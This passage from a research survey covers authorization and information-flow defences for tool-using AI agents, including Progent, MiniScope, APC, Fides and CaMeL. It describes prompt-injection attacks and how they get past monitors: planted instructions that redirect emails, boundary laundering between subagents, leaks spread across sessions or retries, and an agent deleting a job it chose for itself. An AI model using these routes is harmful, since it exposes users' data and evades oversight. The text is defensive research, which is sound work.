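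Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent stops 99.36% of attacks, so 0.64% succeed. The 0.64% is a geometric mean of three attack success rates, which gives extra weight to the lowest. An ordinary average would be about 1.1%. After they revised the rules that failed on AgentBench and AndroidWorld, CSAgent blocked every attack on both. But the developers had already seen those failures, so the result is weak evidence that CSAgent would block new attacks.

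### Matching the request to existing scopes

Conseca, Progent and CSAgent all add a new kind of policy. Two other systems keep OAuth and try to choose better scopes for each task.

In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) place a trusted program called a proxy between the user and the agent. The proxy records the user's original request and passes it to the authorization server. When the agent asks for a token, the server compares the scopes the agent requests with the user's request. For example, if the task is to list a company's search services and the agent also requests permission to list the company's subscriptions, the server can leave that scope out of the token.

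They tried two ways of matching. In the first, a model describes the ideal tool for the task, and software converts that description and those of the available tools into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The software allows the requested tool if it is the closest match and is close enough. This works poorly for tasks that need several tools, because it considers each tool in isolation. In the second, a model judges whether the requested tool is suitable for the task. It doesn't need information about the other tools, which helps when there are thousands of them, but without that information it can't determine whether a less powerful tool would have been enough.

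In both methods, a model makes the key decision and fixed code issues the token. El Helou and colleagues built a dataset called ASTRA, which pairs tasks with both suitable and unsuitable scopes, because no such dataset was available. They therefore measured how accurately scopes were matched to tasks, not how often attacks succeeded. Matching became less accurate as tasks needed more scopes. Even perfect matching can only choose among the scopes a service offers. If the only relevant scope is "send mail", the token will allow mail to Bob as well as to Alice.

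*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) leaves fewer decisions to the model. The agent submits a plan listing its intended tool calls. Fixed code then works out the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan and prompts the user to approve any the agent doesn't already have. As the agent works, the code checks each call and adds the user's real credentials, which the agent never receives.

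Choosing the smallest set is less simple than it sounds, because several scopes may cover the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. The narrowest scope for each call may also add up to more access than one scope that covers them all. Write $x_v = 1$ if the system selects scope $v$ and $x_v = 0$ if it does not, and let $C_i$ be the scopes that cover the $i$-th call in the plan. MiniScope solves

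$$\text{minimize } \sum_v \mathrm{cost}(v)\, x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in C_i} x_v \geq 1 \ \text{ for every call } i.$$

MiniScope measures the breadth of a scope by the number of operations it permits. The solution is exact under this measure, but the measure ignores how harmful the operations are and which data they apply to. A scope that permits one deletion counts as narrower than a scope that permits ten harmless lookups. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events in general supports fewer operations than the scope for reading only public events, so MiniScope treats the general scope as narrower. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure and leave the choice of a good one to later work.

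There may also be several smallest sets, none of which contains another. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope picks one by cost without discussing whether the optimum is unique. A user might care which one it picks, for example if one exposes the mailbox and another the calendar.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on model-generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They measured how close the permissions came to the minimum, rather than how often attacks succeeded. Proprietary language models that chose the permissions directly scored 70% to 83% for optimality, while open-source models scored 20% to 34%. The solver also identified six connectors in real products with more access than necessary. MiniScope guarantees that every call falls within an approved scope, but it doesn't stop an attacker from redirecting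 an agent to another call in the same scope, or to the same call with a different recipient.

### Choosing the plan first

MiniScope finds the least access that a given plan needs, but a different plan might need less. Suppose the assistant proposes to write the report from a broader dataset on the hosted service. MiniScope would correctly calculate that this plan needs two more permissions and would prompt the user to grant them. The user might not realize that the assistant could write the report locally with no extra access.

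Zhou and Zhang propose the rule $A(\pi) \subseteq G$, which avoids this by having the agent first look for an adequate plan whose permissions lie within the grant, as the local plan's do. They also want evaluations to compare the quality of alternative plans and the access each requires, because if a test fixes the plan in advance, a system will get a perfect score for minimizing the permissions of a needlessly intrusive plan.

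An agent may need to explore before it can compare plans, and exploring also requires permissions. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first, since choosing a plan often requires less access than carrying it out. For example, the assistant might be allowed to see the names and sizes of datasets but not to open them.

Most agents have no reason to prefer the less intrusive plan. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attributes this to systems that enforce privilege only when the agent acts and give the planner no information about it. It proposes showing the planner which permissions each option requires. This should help with honest mistakes, but a planner that an attacker has taken over could ignore the information, so fixed code still has to enforce the grant.

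Training may help too. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes an orchestrator trained to give each subagent only the tools and files that its subtask needs. In one case, the orchestrator had to decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal documents justified a reported boundary change. It gave its three subagents considerably narrower access than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. This is only one case, so it doesn't establish how reliably the model limits access.

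### Misreading the task

If a model writes the wrong policy, fixed code will still enforce it. The model may misjudge what the user wants, or the request may be ambiguous. For example, "Send the report to the team" doesn't specify whether the team includes contractors. On ASB, most attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told these tools from legitimate ones without knowing in advance which to trust. Their handwritten rules, which used that knowledge, blocked every attack.

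A policy can also be too narrow. El Helou and colleagues warn that strict matching may withhold something the agent turns out to need, whereas older systems usually err by allowing too much. Withholding too much does less damage because the agent can report the refusal, but a user who often sees these refusals may turn the system off.

Defenders reply that a written policy at least lets someone find the mistake before the agent acts. Conseca can show the user the policy and its reasons first, although the mismatch in its sample policy shows that this works only if the reasons are accurate. Organizations can also use Progent to write general rules that apply to every task, and a derived policy cannot allow a call that those rules forbid. If the system also checks the user's own permissions, as OpenFGA recommends, a misreading can at worst give the agent everything the user can do within those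 rules, which is access that many agents already have.

An imperfect derived policy is probably better than a broad fixed one for an assistant that handles many kinds of requests. The case for derived policies is weaker for an agent that does the same job every day. An expert can write careful rules for paying invoices, and having a model write new ones for each invoice adds a source of error. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept this, and expect developers to combine derived policies with expert ones and user confirmation where the risk is high.

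### Text from an attacker

A model that turns text into permissions is an attractive target for attackers. Conseca protects it by showing it only trusted information, so the model cannot plan for tasks whose content lies in untrusted text, such as a request to do whatever a manager's email asks. The policy for such a task must either forbid most of what the email might require or allow the agent a great deal in advance. In the forwarding test, Conseca produced the permissive kind of policy for the task of acting on urgent emails, and anyone who could send an urgent email could have used that permission.

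Deciding what to trust is also difficult. Conseca's prototype treated file names as trusted, but the name of a saved attachment often comes from the sender. Tsai and Bagdasarian themselves note that even an email address could be long enough to contain instructions.

The user's request is the one input that Conseca and Progent both trust, but it too may include an outsider's words, such as a pasted message from a customer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could lead such a system to derive broader permissions than the user intended. MiniScope trusts neither the full text of the prompt nor the plan, and relies on the user to notice when the plan needs an unexpected permission.

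Progent's model reads untrusted text when it revises a policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that hostile text in a tool's output might lead the model to relax the rules. Progent has two protections against this. First, without seeing the output, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. If so, a model drafts the change with the output in view, and the solver flags any expansion of permissions. This prevents the rules from loosening unnoticed, but whoever approves expansions still decides whether they loosen.

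*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a stricter approach for coding agents. Its system, CapScope, has a model predict what the task will need before any project text or tool output is available. Software turns the prediction into a limit on permissions for the whole task, and subagents can receive only permissions within that limit. An instruction planted in the project's files comes too late to raise it. This combines the two views well, since the task determines the first grant and attenuation protects it from then on. But it keeps attenuation's weakness, because a prediction made before anyone has opened the files must either allow more than the task needs or sometimes allow too little.

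### A policy that goes stale

A policy that is correct when the model writes it can become wrong when the user changes the task. If the user interrupts to tell the assistant to check the returns ledger before emailing Alice, the policy in the table still allows the email and doesn't allow the assistant to open the ledger.

The obvious answer is to derive the policy again, though the systems differ in how well they do this. Conseca writes a policy for each new request, and CSAgent extracts the user's intents again when new instructions arrive. Both should detect the change if the agent's software passes on the interruption. The model also has to read the new message together with the original one, because a policy based only on the interruption would stop the assistant from drafting the report.

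Progent, as Shi and colleagues describe it, derives the first policy from the user's opening request and revises it when a tool returns a result. It has no step for revising the policy when the user sends a second message, although a developer could add one. Allowing the agent to open the ledger would then expand the policy and need approval, while withdrawing permission to email Alice would narrow it and take effect at once.

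MiniScope can add access to the ledger but would not withdraw the email permission. When a task needs more scopes, it calculates the smallest addition and keeps everything the user has already granted. A permission lasts until the session ends, unless the user allowed it for only one operation or chose to allow it always. The user can revoke a permission by hand, but has to remember that it exists.

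A permission can last longer than the need for it, even if the goal never changes. Once the assistant has finished the draft, it no longer needs to read the records, but the rule allowing this remains in force and every use would pass the check. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. Thomas and Sandhu's limits on use were an early attempt to maintain least privilege over time. They require the system to record what the agent has already done, and a policy derived only from the request does not contain that record.

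## The view that permissions should depend on what has already happened

An assistant that may read a confidential file and may send email can leak the file without making a forbidden call. A policy that evaluates each call separately can prevent the leak only by forbidding either reading or sending, and many jobs need both. A system that records the agent's past actions can allow each action until the two together become dangerous. A *composition restriction* is a rule against combining actions that the policy allows separately.

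### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gives a mathematical model of a rule that financial firms already followed and that had the authority of law in Britain. Under the rule, an analyst may not advise a company while holding inside information about its competitor. The model sorts files by company and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may open any company's files. Once the analyst opens the files of either of two competing oil companies, the other's files are off limits, but a bank's files are still available.

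The computer keeps a table of who has opened which file. Write $y(o)$ for the company that file $o$ concerns and $x(o)$ for its conflict-of-interest class. A person may open $o$ if, for every file $o'$ they have already opened,

$$y(o) = y(o') \quad \text{or} \quad x(o) \neq x(o').$$

Brewer and Nash argued that Bell-LaPadula, the standard military model of the time, could not express this policy, because it decides access from fixed labels on people and files. A firm could label each analyst in advance with a set of companies that do not compete, but analysts would then lose their free choice of companies. And if one analyst fell ill and another had to take over a client, the labels would not show whether the replacement had already opened a competitor's files.

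The model also restricts writing, because an analyst could otherwise copy Oil Company A's information into the bank's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could read it. Analysts may write to a company's files only if they cannot read confidential information about any other company. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this left very little room to write anything, and proposed adding new walls as information moved. Brewer and Nash did exempt *sanitized* information, which someone has disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it concerns.

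They also insisted that the record follow the human user across programs. Otherwise a user could open two competitors' files by using a different program for each. An orchestrator with two subagents could do the same if each subagent had its own record.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies the idea to delegation. The Agentic Principal Chain (APC) keeps one record for the whole session, covering the orchestrator and every subagent. Software outside the model maintains the record, so nothing the model writes can erase it.

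Each agent has a scope $S = (R, A, D, X)$. $R$ is the set of resources it may use, $A$ the types of action it may take, $D$ the classes of data it may handle, and $X$ the set of forbidden combinations. When an agent with scope $S$ delegates to an agent whose role has scope $S' = (R', A', D', X')$, the recipient gets

$$(R \cap R',\ A \cap A',\ D \cap D',\ X \cup X').$$

The first three parts can only shrink, as under attenuation, while the list of prohibitions can only grow. A prohibition from a subagent's role does not apply to the orchestrator above it, so a prohibition meant for the whole session must be in the scope from the start.

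Six budgets limit a session's delegation depth, total potential damage, number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, mixing of different domains, and computation. A subagent's running total for potential damage starts at its parent's current total.

Before each action, the software checks six things and refuses the action if any of them fails:

1. The agent is an identified member of the delegation chain.
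2. The action is within the agent's scope, completes no forbidden combination and fits the budgets.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so that nobody can replay an old one.
4. If the action's potential impact exceeds a threshold, the agent has a single-use approval for exactly this action.
5. The system can store evidence of the action before it happens.
6. The action fits the intent that the user declared at the start.

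The combinations refer to types of action, such as "read" or "send externally", and an administrator assigns each tool to one type. The two types in a forbidden pair cannot both be used in the same session, in either order. This rule is stricter than necessary to prevent leaks, because an agent that sends a message before reading a confidential file has not leaked the file's contents.

APC can also forbid longer sequences of actions in a fixed order. For example, an agent might read a confidential document, write its contents to another file and then send that file to a colleague who should not have it. Each pair of these actions may be harmless, so a rule has to name all three. The rule still applies if the agent takes unrelated actions in between.

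### The composition theorem

Suppose a policy lists outcomes that must never happen, such as confidential data leaving the company. If each outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types, and $X$ contains such a pair for every outcome, then by Muruaga's theorem no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of these outcomes.

Let $H$ be the set of action types that the session has already used. The software refuses an action of type $t$ if $H$ contains a type $t'$ with $\{t, t'\} \in X$. Suppose that a sequence of permitted actions produced a forbidden outcome. It must have included actions of two types, $t_i$ and $t_j$, with $\{t_i, t_j\} \in X$. Say the action of type $t_j$ came later. When the software checked that action, $t_i$ was already in $H$, so the software would have refused it, which contradicts the assumption that every action was permitted. The same argument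 works for longer sequences, because the software refuses whichever action would complete one.

The theorem depends on three assumptions. The list of forbidden combinations must cover every outcome the policy should prevent. The system must check actions one at a time, since two subagents acting at once could each pass the check before the other's action was in the record. The list must also stay the same throughout the session. The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because somebody has to work out in advance which combinations are dangerous.

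### The report for Alice

Suppose the company forbids combining "read records" with "send externally", and counts both emails to outsiders and uploads to the hosted service as external sending. The assistant reads the approved records, and the software allows this and logs it. The assistant then starts the reviewer, whose scope covers only the draft. If an attacker takes over the reviewer and tries to upload the draft, the software refuses. The upload is outside the reviewer's scope, and it would also complete the forbidden combination, even though the reviewer never read a record. The shared log would likewise stop one agent from emailing customer data that another had read, if both worked in the same session.

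But the software also stops the assistant from emailing the finished report to Alice, because that too is external sending after reading records. Under APC, the software lifts the prohibition on this pair of action types if the intent declared before the session explicitly authorizes both. The assistant can then send the report, but its history no longer prevents it from sending the raw records. Uploads also become possible, unless the company gives them their own type.

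Other checks have to cover what the history check misses. The declared intent can limit which resources each type of action may target, so the company could exclude Bob by treating each recipient as a separate resource. Muruaga otherwise leaves a call's parameters to other systems, except in approvals, which contain a hash of the action, its target and its parameters. A manager's approval to send the reviewed report to Alice therefore does not cover another recipient, or another file if the attachment is among the parameters. When a task's purpose is to send out what the agent has read, the history check contributes little, and most of the protection comes from the approval.

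### Attacks on the Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga tested APC on the 1,054 InjecAgent cases, assuming that the model always obeyed the attacker. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | All forbidden pairs | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

The theorem predicts the result for data theft, since every such attack retrieves data and then sends it out. That result doesn't show that the rules are practical, because the test did not check whether they would also block legitimate messages. The result with the missing pair shows how much the protection depends on a complete list. Most direct-harm attacks succeeded even with the full list because many of them need only one permitted action, so there is no combination to forbid.

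Errors can also come from assigning a tool to the wrong type. On ASB, APC blocked all 200 disruptive attacks but let through 60 of 200 stealthy ones. Those 60 used two kinds of data-export tool that had been classed as "write" for the test. An existing rule would have blocked both kinds if they had been classed as external sending.

For AgentDojo, Muruaga simulated a hijacked model by inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without APC, depending on the domain and method, and in none with it. Across all kinds of attack, 18 of 609 succeeded despite APC. In 14 of these, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, because no rule forbade deleting after reading. That domain's rules had a perfect score on Muruaga's measure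 of completeness, which counts only outcomes that whoever wrote the rules thought to list.

The simulated attack always came at the same moment, and Muruaga notes that a real attacker could mix harmful calls with legitimate ones over many steps. He designed the 24 attack variants himself, and APC stopped 23 of them. The remaining one read the data in one session and sent it in another.

### A graph of who influenced whom

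APC records which types of action have occurred but not how information passed between them. SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues built to prevent failures like the one in their smart-lock experiment, records both. As the agents work, it builds a graph whose nodes are users, agents, tools and databases. It adds an arrow each time an agent calls a tool, a tool returns a result, a database supplies text or one agent sends another a message.

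Each SEAgent rule describes a path through the graph, sets conditions on the labels of the nodes along it, and specifies whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. Rules can also check a tool's arguments, for example to require a particular web domain. Each tool has five labels, which describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. Agents and databases have fewer labels. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

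One rule denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many steps lie between them. In the smart-lock case, the path ran from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent kept the door locked even though the lock agent was trusted. Once an agent has received unverified text from outside, another rule bars it from writing or executing with a moderately or highly sensitive tool. This rule can stop the single harmful actions that APC missed, because it depends on what the agent read beforehand.

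No attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, while 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. The models in these tests ignored many of the attacks even without SEAgent, so this was an easier test than Muruaga's. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies among several agents, and the only evidence there is the smart-lock case.

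Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's false positives on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tool-using tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% (two tasks) of those that needed three or more. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would prevent the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so SEAgent would be treating text that an attacker could have written as trusted. They tested ordinary work with several agents without the rules, so they give no false-positive rate for delegation.

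### Labels on the data

SEAgent tracks influence between whole agents. Once an agent has read a suspicious page, all its later actions lie on a path from that page, whether or not the page affected them. *Information-flow control* is more precise because software labels each piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) had already described the Chinese Wall as a way to prevent information flows that cause conflicts of interest.

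Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system called Fides. Each label has two parts, an integrity level $i$, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a set $r$ of people allowed to read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

$$(i_1, r_1) \sqcup (i_2, r_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\ r_1 \cap r_2),$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is untrusted if either part is. Suppose the user, a manager and Alice may read one record, and the user, the manager and Bob may read another. Only the user and the manager may read a draft based on both.

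Fides checks these labels before each tool call. An action with consequences, such as a payment, needs a trusted label, meaning that no untrusted text influenced the decision. Data may go only to people in its set of readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same policies and requires tools that send data out to meet only one of these two conditions. The draft can therefore go to Alice on the user's own instruction, even though the second record excludes her.

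If the model reads one untrusted document, everything it writes afterwards becomes untrusted too. Fides delays this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a separate model with no tools extract an answer in a fixed format. A planted request to copy Bob stays inside the variable. Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo with appropriate policies. Hiding text is not enough by itself, because attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including Fides, when the policy checks were switched off.

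CaMeL (Debenedetti and others, 2025) is stricter. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program for the whole task before the agent reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policies at each tool call. A quarantined model without tools handles untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this text can affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, but cannot add a new one.

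Untrusted text can still change the values that the program uses. In Ji and colleagues' test, an agent running CaMeL kept to its plan but gave the wrong person access to a front door. The owner had asked it to give a daughter access using an ID in a recent message, and an attacker's text supplied a different ID. A policy that accepted only trusted IDs would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's request, because the real ID came from the same untrusted message.

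### Labels that survive delegation

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL on every agent does not protect the group. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One subagent fetched the data from a database that contained a planted instruction, and CaMeL kept that text away from the planning models of both the subagent and the orchestrator. But the orchestrator then included the summary in its request to a second subagent, which treated the request as coming from its user. That subagent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

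They call this *boundary laundering*. The same loss of provenance occurs when an assistant tells a subagent to "send the reviewed summary to Alice and Bob". They also prove that if agents can pass tool results to one another in their requests, any group of two or more with an untrusted tool has some task in which untrusted data can change an agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of values derived from tools. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message, which must not depend on any tool's output, but receives only the names of the values. In the office example, the message would be "send the attached summary to the given recipient", with the summary and Alice's address as separate values. The interpreter enforces the split and preserves each value's labels, so a policy about who may read a record still applies after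 several handovers.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo tasks that they had divided among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The success rate without CaMeL varied widely between models, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 0% for GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off all policies on data, so the figures measure the effect of protecting the plan, not of checking labels.

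The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, with one parent each. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely would need further rules. Untrusted data can still influence which of the branches written by the planning models the agents follow.

### Combinations nobody listed

The 39.9% result strongly supports the objection that someone will forget a rule. SEAgent has the same weakness, since it allows any action that no rule matches. Muruaga replies that the number of rules depends on how many outcomes a company wants to prevent, not on how many tools it has. The AgentDojo domains needed only three to seven forbidden pairs each, plus two to eight longer sequences. A short list is easier to review, but it can still be missing an obvious entry, as the four deleted files show.

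Label tracking is a better reply because nobody has to list dangerous sequences. If a confidential record passes through five tools before reaching the mail service, its label stays with it. The company still has to label its sources correctly, set a policy for each tool that acts or sends data out, and trust the software that computes the labels.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in that software. In a simplified version of their example, a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL can also leak a secret through retries, because whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Multi-CaMeL inherits the first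 problem but not the second, because it does not retry. Fides does not track what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions, because Costa and colleagues considered stricter tracking too restrictive.

Garby and colleagues respond with a small programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that, for every program written in it, changing secret data does not change the probability of anything an unauthorized observer can see. This guarantee leaves aside whether a program finishes. Exceptions must appear explicitly in the program, where a reviewer can find them. An agent written in this language resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The proof removes doubts about how labels spread, but an administrator can still attach the wrong label.

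### Histories that end with the session

APC's record ends with the session. An agent could save confidential data on Monday and email it on Tuesday, when the new session's record is empty. Muruaga acknowledges this limitation and leaves tracking across sessions to future work.

If a company kept the record indefinitely, as the Chinese Wall does, a busy assistant would within weeks have read something confidential in every department, and a rule against sending after reading confidential material would stop it from sending anything. The design of SEAgent raised a smaller version of this problem. If the graph persisted between exchanges, a web search in one would make a request for a photo in the next look like an attack. Clearing the graph but keeping the conversation could let an instruction planted in the search results take effect later without the graph showing where it came from.

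SEAgent therefore clears both after each exchange and stores past requests and tool results separately. When a new request needs an earlier entry, a model retrieves it and the software restores the part of the graph that shows its origin, so the history returns only with the data it concerns. Labels on stored files would work the same way, because a file labeled confidential on Monday would still be labeled confidential on Tuesday. Zhou and Zhang also describe GAAP, a system that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. Attaching the history to the data seems better than keeping one long record per agent, but it fails when the data pass through a service that does not preserve labels.

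### Labels that spread until little is allowed

Combining data can only make a label more restrictive. An assistant that reads enough documents will eventually hold text that nobody outside the company may receive, and its decisions will count as untrusted. Enforcing these restrictions makes the assistant considerably less useful. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on the banking tasks.

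Kolluri and colleagues attribute part of this to planning models not knowing the policies. Their agent, Prudentia, extends Fides with a description of each tool's policy and the current label of the agent's context. Before opening a variable, Prudentia must explain why it needs the contents and what it will do next. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 35.5% for an agent with labels but no hidden variables.

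Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a document, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, this and the better planning reduced human interventions from 36.8 to 19.2 across the tasks that each system completed. Those runs contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request. A user who endorses an email without noticing a planted eleventh item also makes that item trusted.

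Another way to limit the spread is to restrict answers to a fixed format. Fides can label a yes-or-no answer as carrying at most one bit, and a policy may then allow the answer to influence an action even if it comes from untrusted text. An attacker can usually do little with one bit. But Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for external release, where a single "yes" could release confidential data.

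### Legitimate work that resembles an attack

The user asked the assistant to read company records and email the result to Alice, an outsider, which is also what a thief would do. The 14 AgentDojo attacks that matched the type of the user's task raise the same difficulty. More specific action types would separate some of these cases, for example by distinguishing creating a calendar event from editing a file. They would not help when the user wants one calendar event and the attacker wants another. In that case, the software has to check the details of the call, as the policies derived from the task do.

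Brewer and Nash's exemption for sanitized information suggests a way to let the report through. The company could label the records and the draft for employees only, then add Alice to the draft's permitted readers once someone has reviewed it and removed anything confidential. Computer scientists call this *declassification*. The raw records would keep their original label, so the assistant could send Alice only the reviewed report. For this to work, the policy would have to require Alice to be a permitted reader even when the instruction to send came from the user.

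Brewer and Nash assumed that sanitization was possible, but it is harder with free text, where one sentence can reveal a confidential figure. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether private information may be released often depends on the situation, and they preferred to ask the user about each message. In either case, the record can show that a review took place, but the company still has to decide whose review is enough to lift the restriction.

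## Who may enlarge an agent's permissions during a task

Halfway through the report for Alice, the user asks the assistant to check its figures against the returns ledger, which the grant does not cover. Researchers disagree about who, if anyone, should be able to let the assistant open the ledger at that point.

On the strictest view, permissions should never grow within a session. CapScope works this way, fixing one limit for the whole task. This leaves attackers no procedure for enlarging permissions that they could exploit. If a task turns out to need more permissions, the user starts again with a new grant, which also discards any hostile text the agent has read.

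The argument against a fixed limit is that an agent may learn what it needs only after seeing intermediate results, as Zhou and Zhang point out. The limit must then either stop some work or be generous from the start. Users under pressure tend to choose a generous limit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Those users were probably avoiding frequent prompts rather than a fixed limit, but a fixed limit that often blocked work would also tempt users to bypass it.

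### Resolving a choice and expanding a grant

Not every new detail enlarges a grant. Looking up Alice's address in the company directory *resolves* a choice the user had left open, whereas obeying the document's request to copy Bob would *expand* the grant. With $[\![P]\!]$ again standing for the effects that policy $P$ allows, resolution picks one of those effects. Expansion replaces $P$ with a policy $P'$ that allows something new:

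$$[\![P']\!] \not\subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

Zhou and Zhang argue that resolution needs a source with good evidence, while expansion needs one with the right to change the grant. The directory can be excellent evidence about addresses without having any authority over who receives the report. The quality of the evidence still matters, because anyone who can edit Alice's entry can redirect the report without expanding the grant.

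A user can also authorize some adaptation in advance, for example by telling the agent to follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. The list can then determine which of those actions the agent takes, but any action outside the set would still expand the agent's permissions.

A vague request can make it unclear what the user has authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job" to an agent, which then searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic counts this as unauthorized because the user had not chosen that job and it might have belonged to someone else, though the agent was arguably only working out which job the user meant. Anthropic's general rule is that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

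When a task does need an expansion, permission can come from several sources:

| Source | Who judges the request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | The user or a designated reviewer, when the agent asks | People stop reading, or the prompt hides what matters |
| A rule agreed in advance | Nobody, since software applies the rule | The rule may not fit the case |
| A reviewing model | A second model, when the agent asks | The model can misread consent or be misled |
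| A staged grant | Whoever approves the next stage, after limited exploration | Exploring can itself expose data |

### Approval by a person

The user may give the assistant access to the returns ledger if they are allowed to read it themselves and company policy permits the delegation. However, it is unclear whether people look at what they approve.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports, so the true level of attention is probably lower.

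Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence on its own, because most requests are probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which replaced the text of one prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

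Anthropic was arguing for its automatic reviewer, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Someone guarding a company's production database might do better. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, which fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues about repeated prompts.

Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the missing information may also lie in earlier steps. A prompt to email a file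 doesn't show that the agent compiled it from confidential records.

One remedy is to show reviewers the effects of a command instead of its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated container, records what it changes and which connections it attempts, and undoes the changes if the reviewer refuses. They tested it on pairs of tasks in which the user's request and the command were identical, but in one version the command ran a tool that secretly destroyed files. A reviewing model that read the whole conversation but not the effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions and let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous ones. When the model saw the effects, these rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%.

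Wu and colleagues tested models as reviewers, but human reviewers lack the same information and would probably benefit too. The method suits commands whose effects stay on one machine. It cannot undo a sent email, and a malicious tool could run harmlessly during the trial and cause harm later.

### Rules agreed in advance

A rule can spare the user from repeated decisions. Claude Code and Codex both let users permanently allow chosen commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff who used Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program.

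In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether ordinary users could write better rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that a model had escalated. A third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

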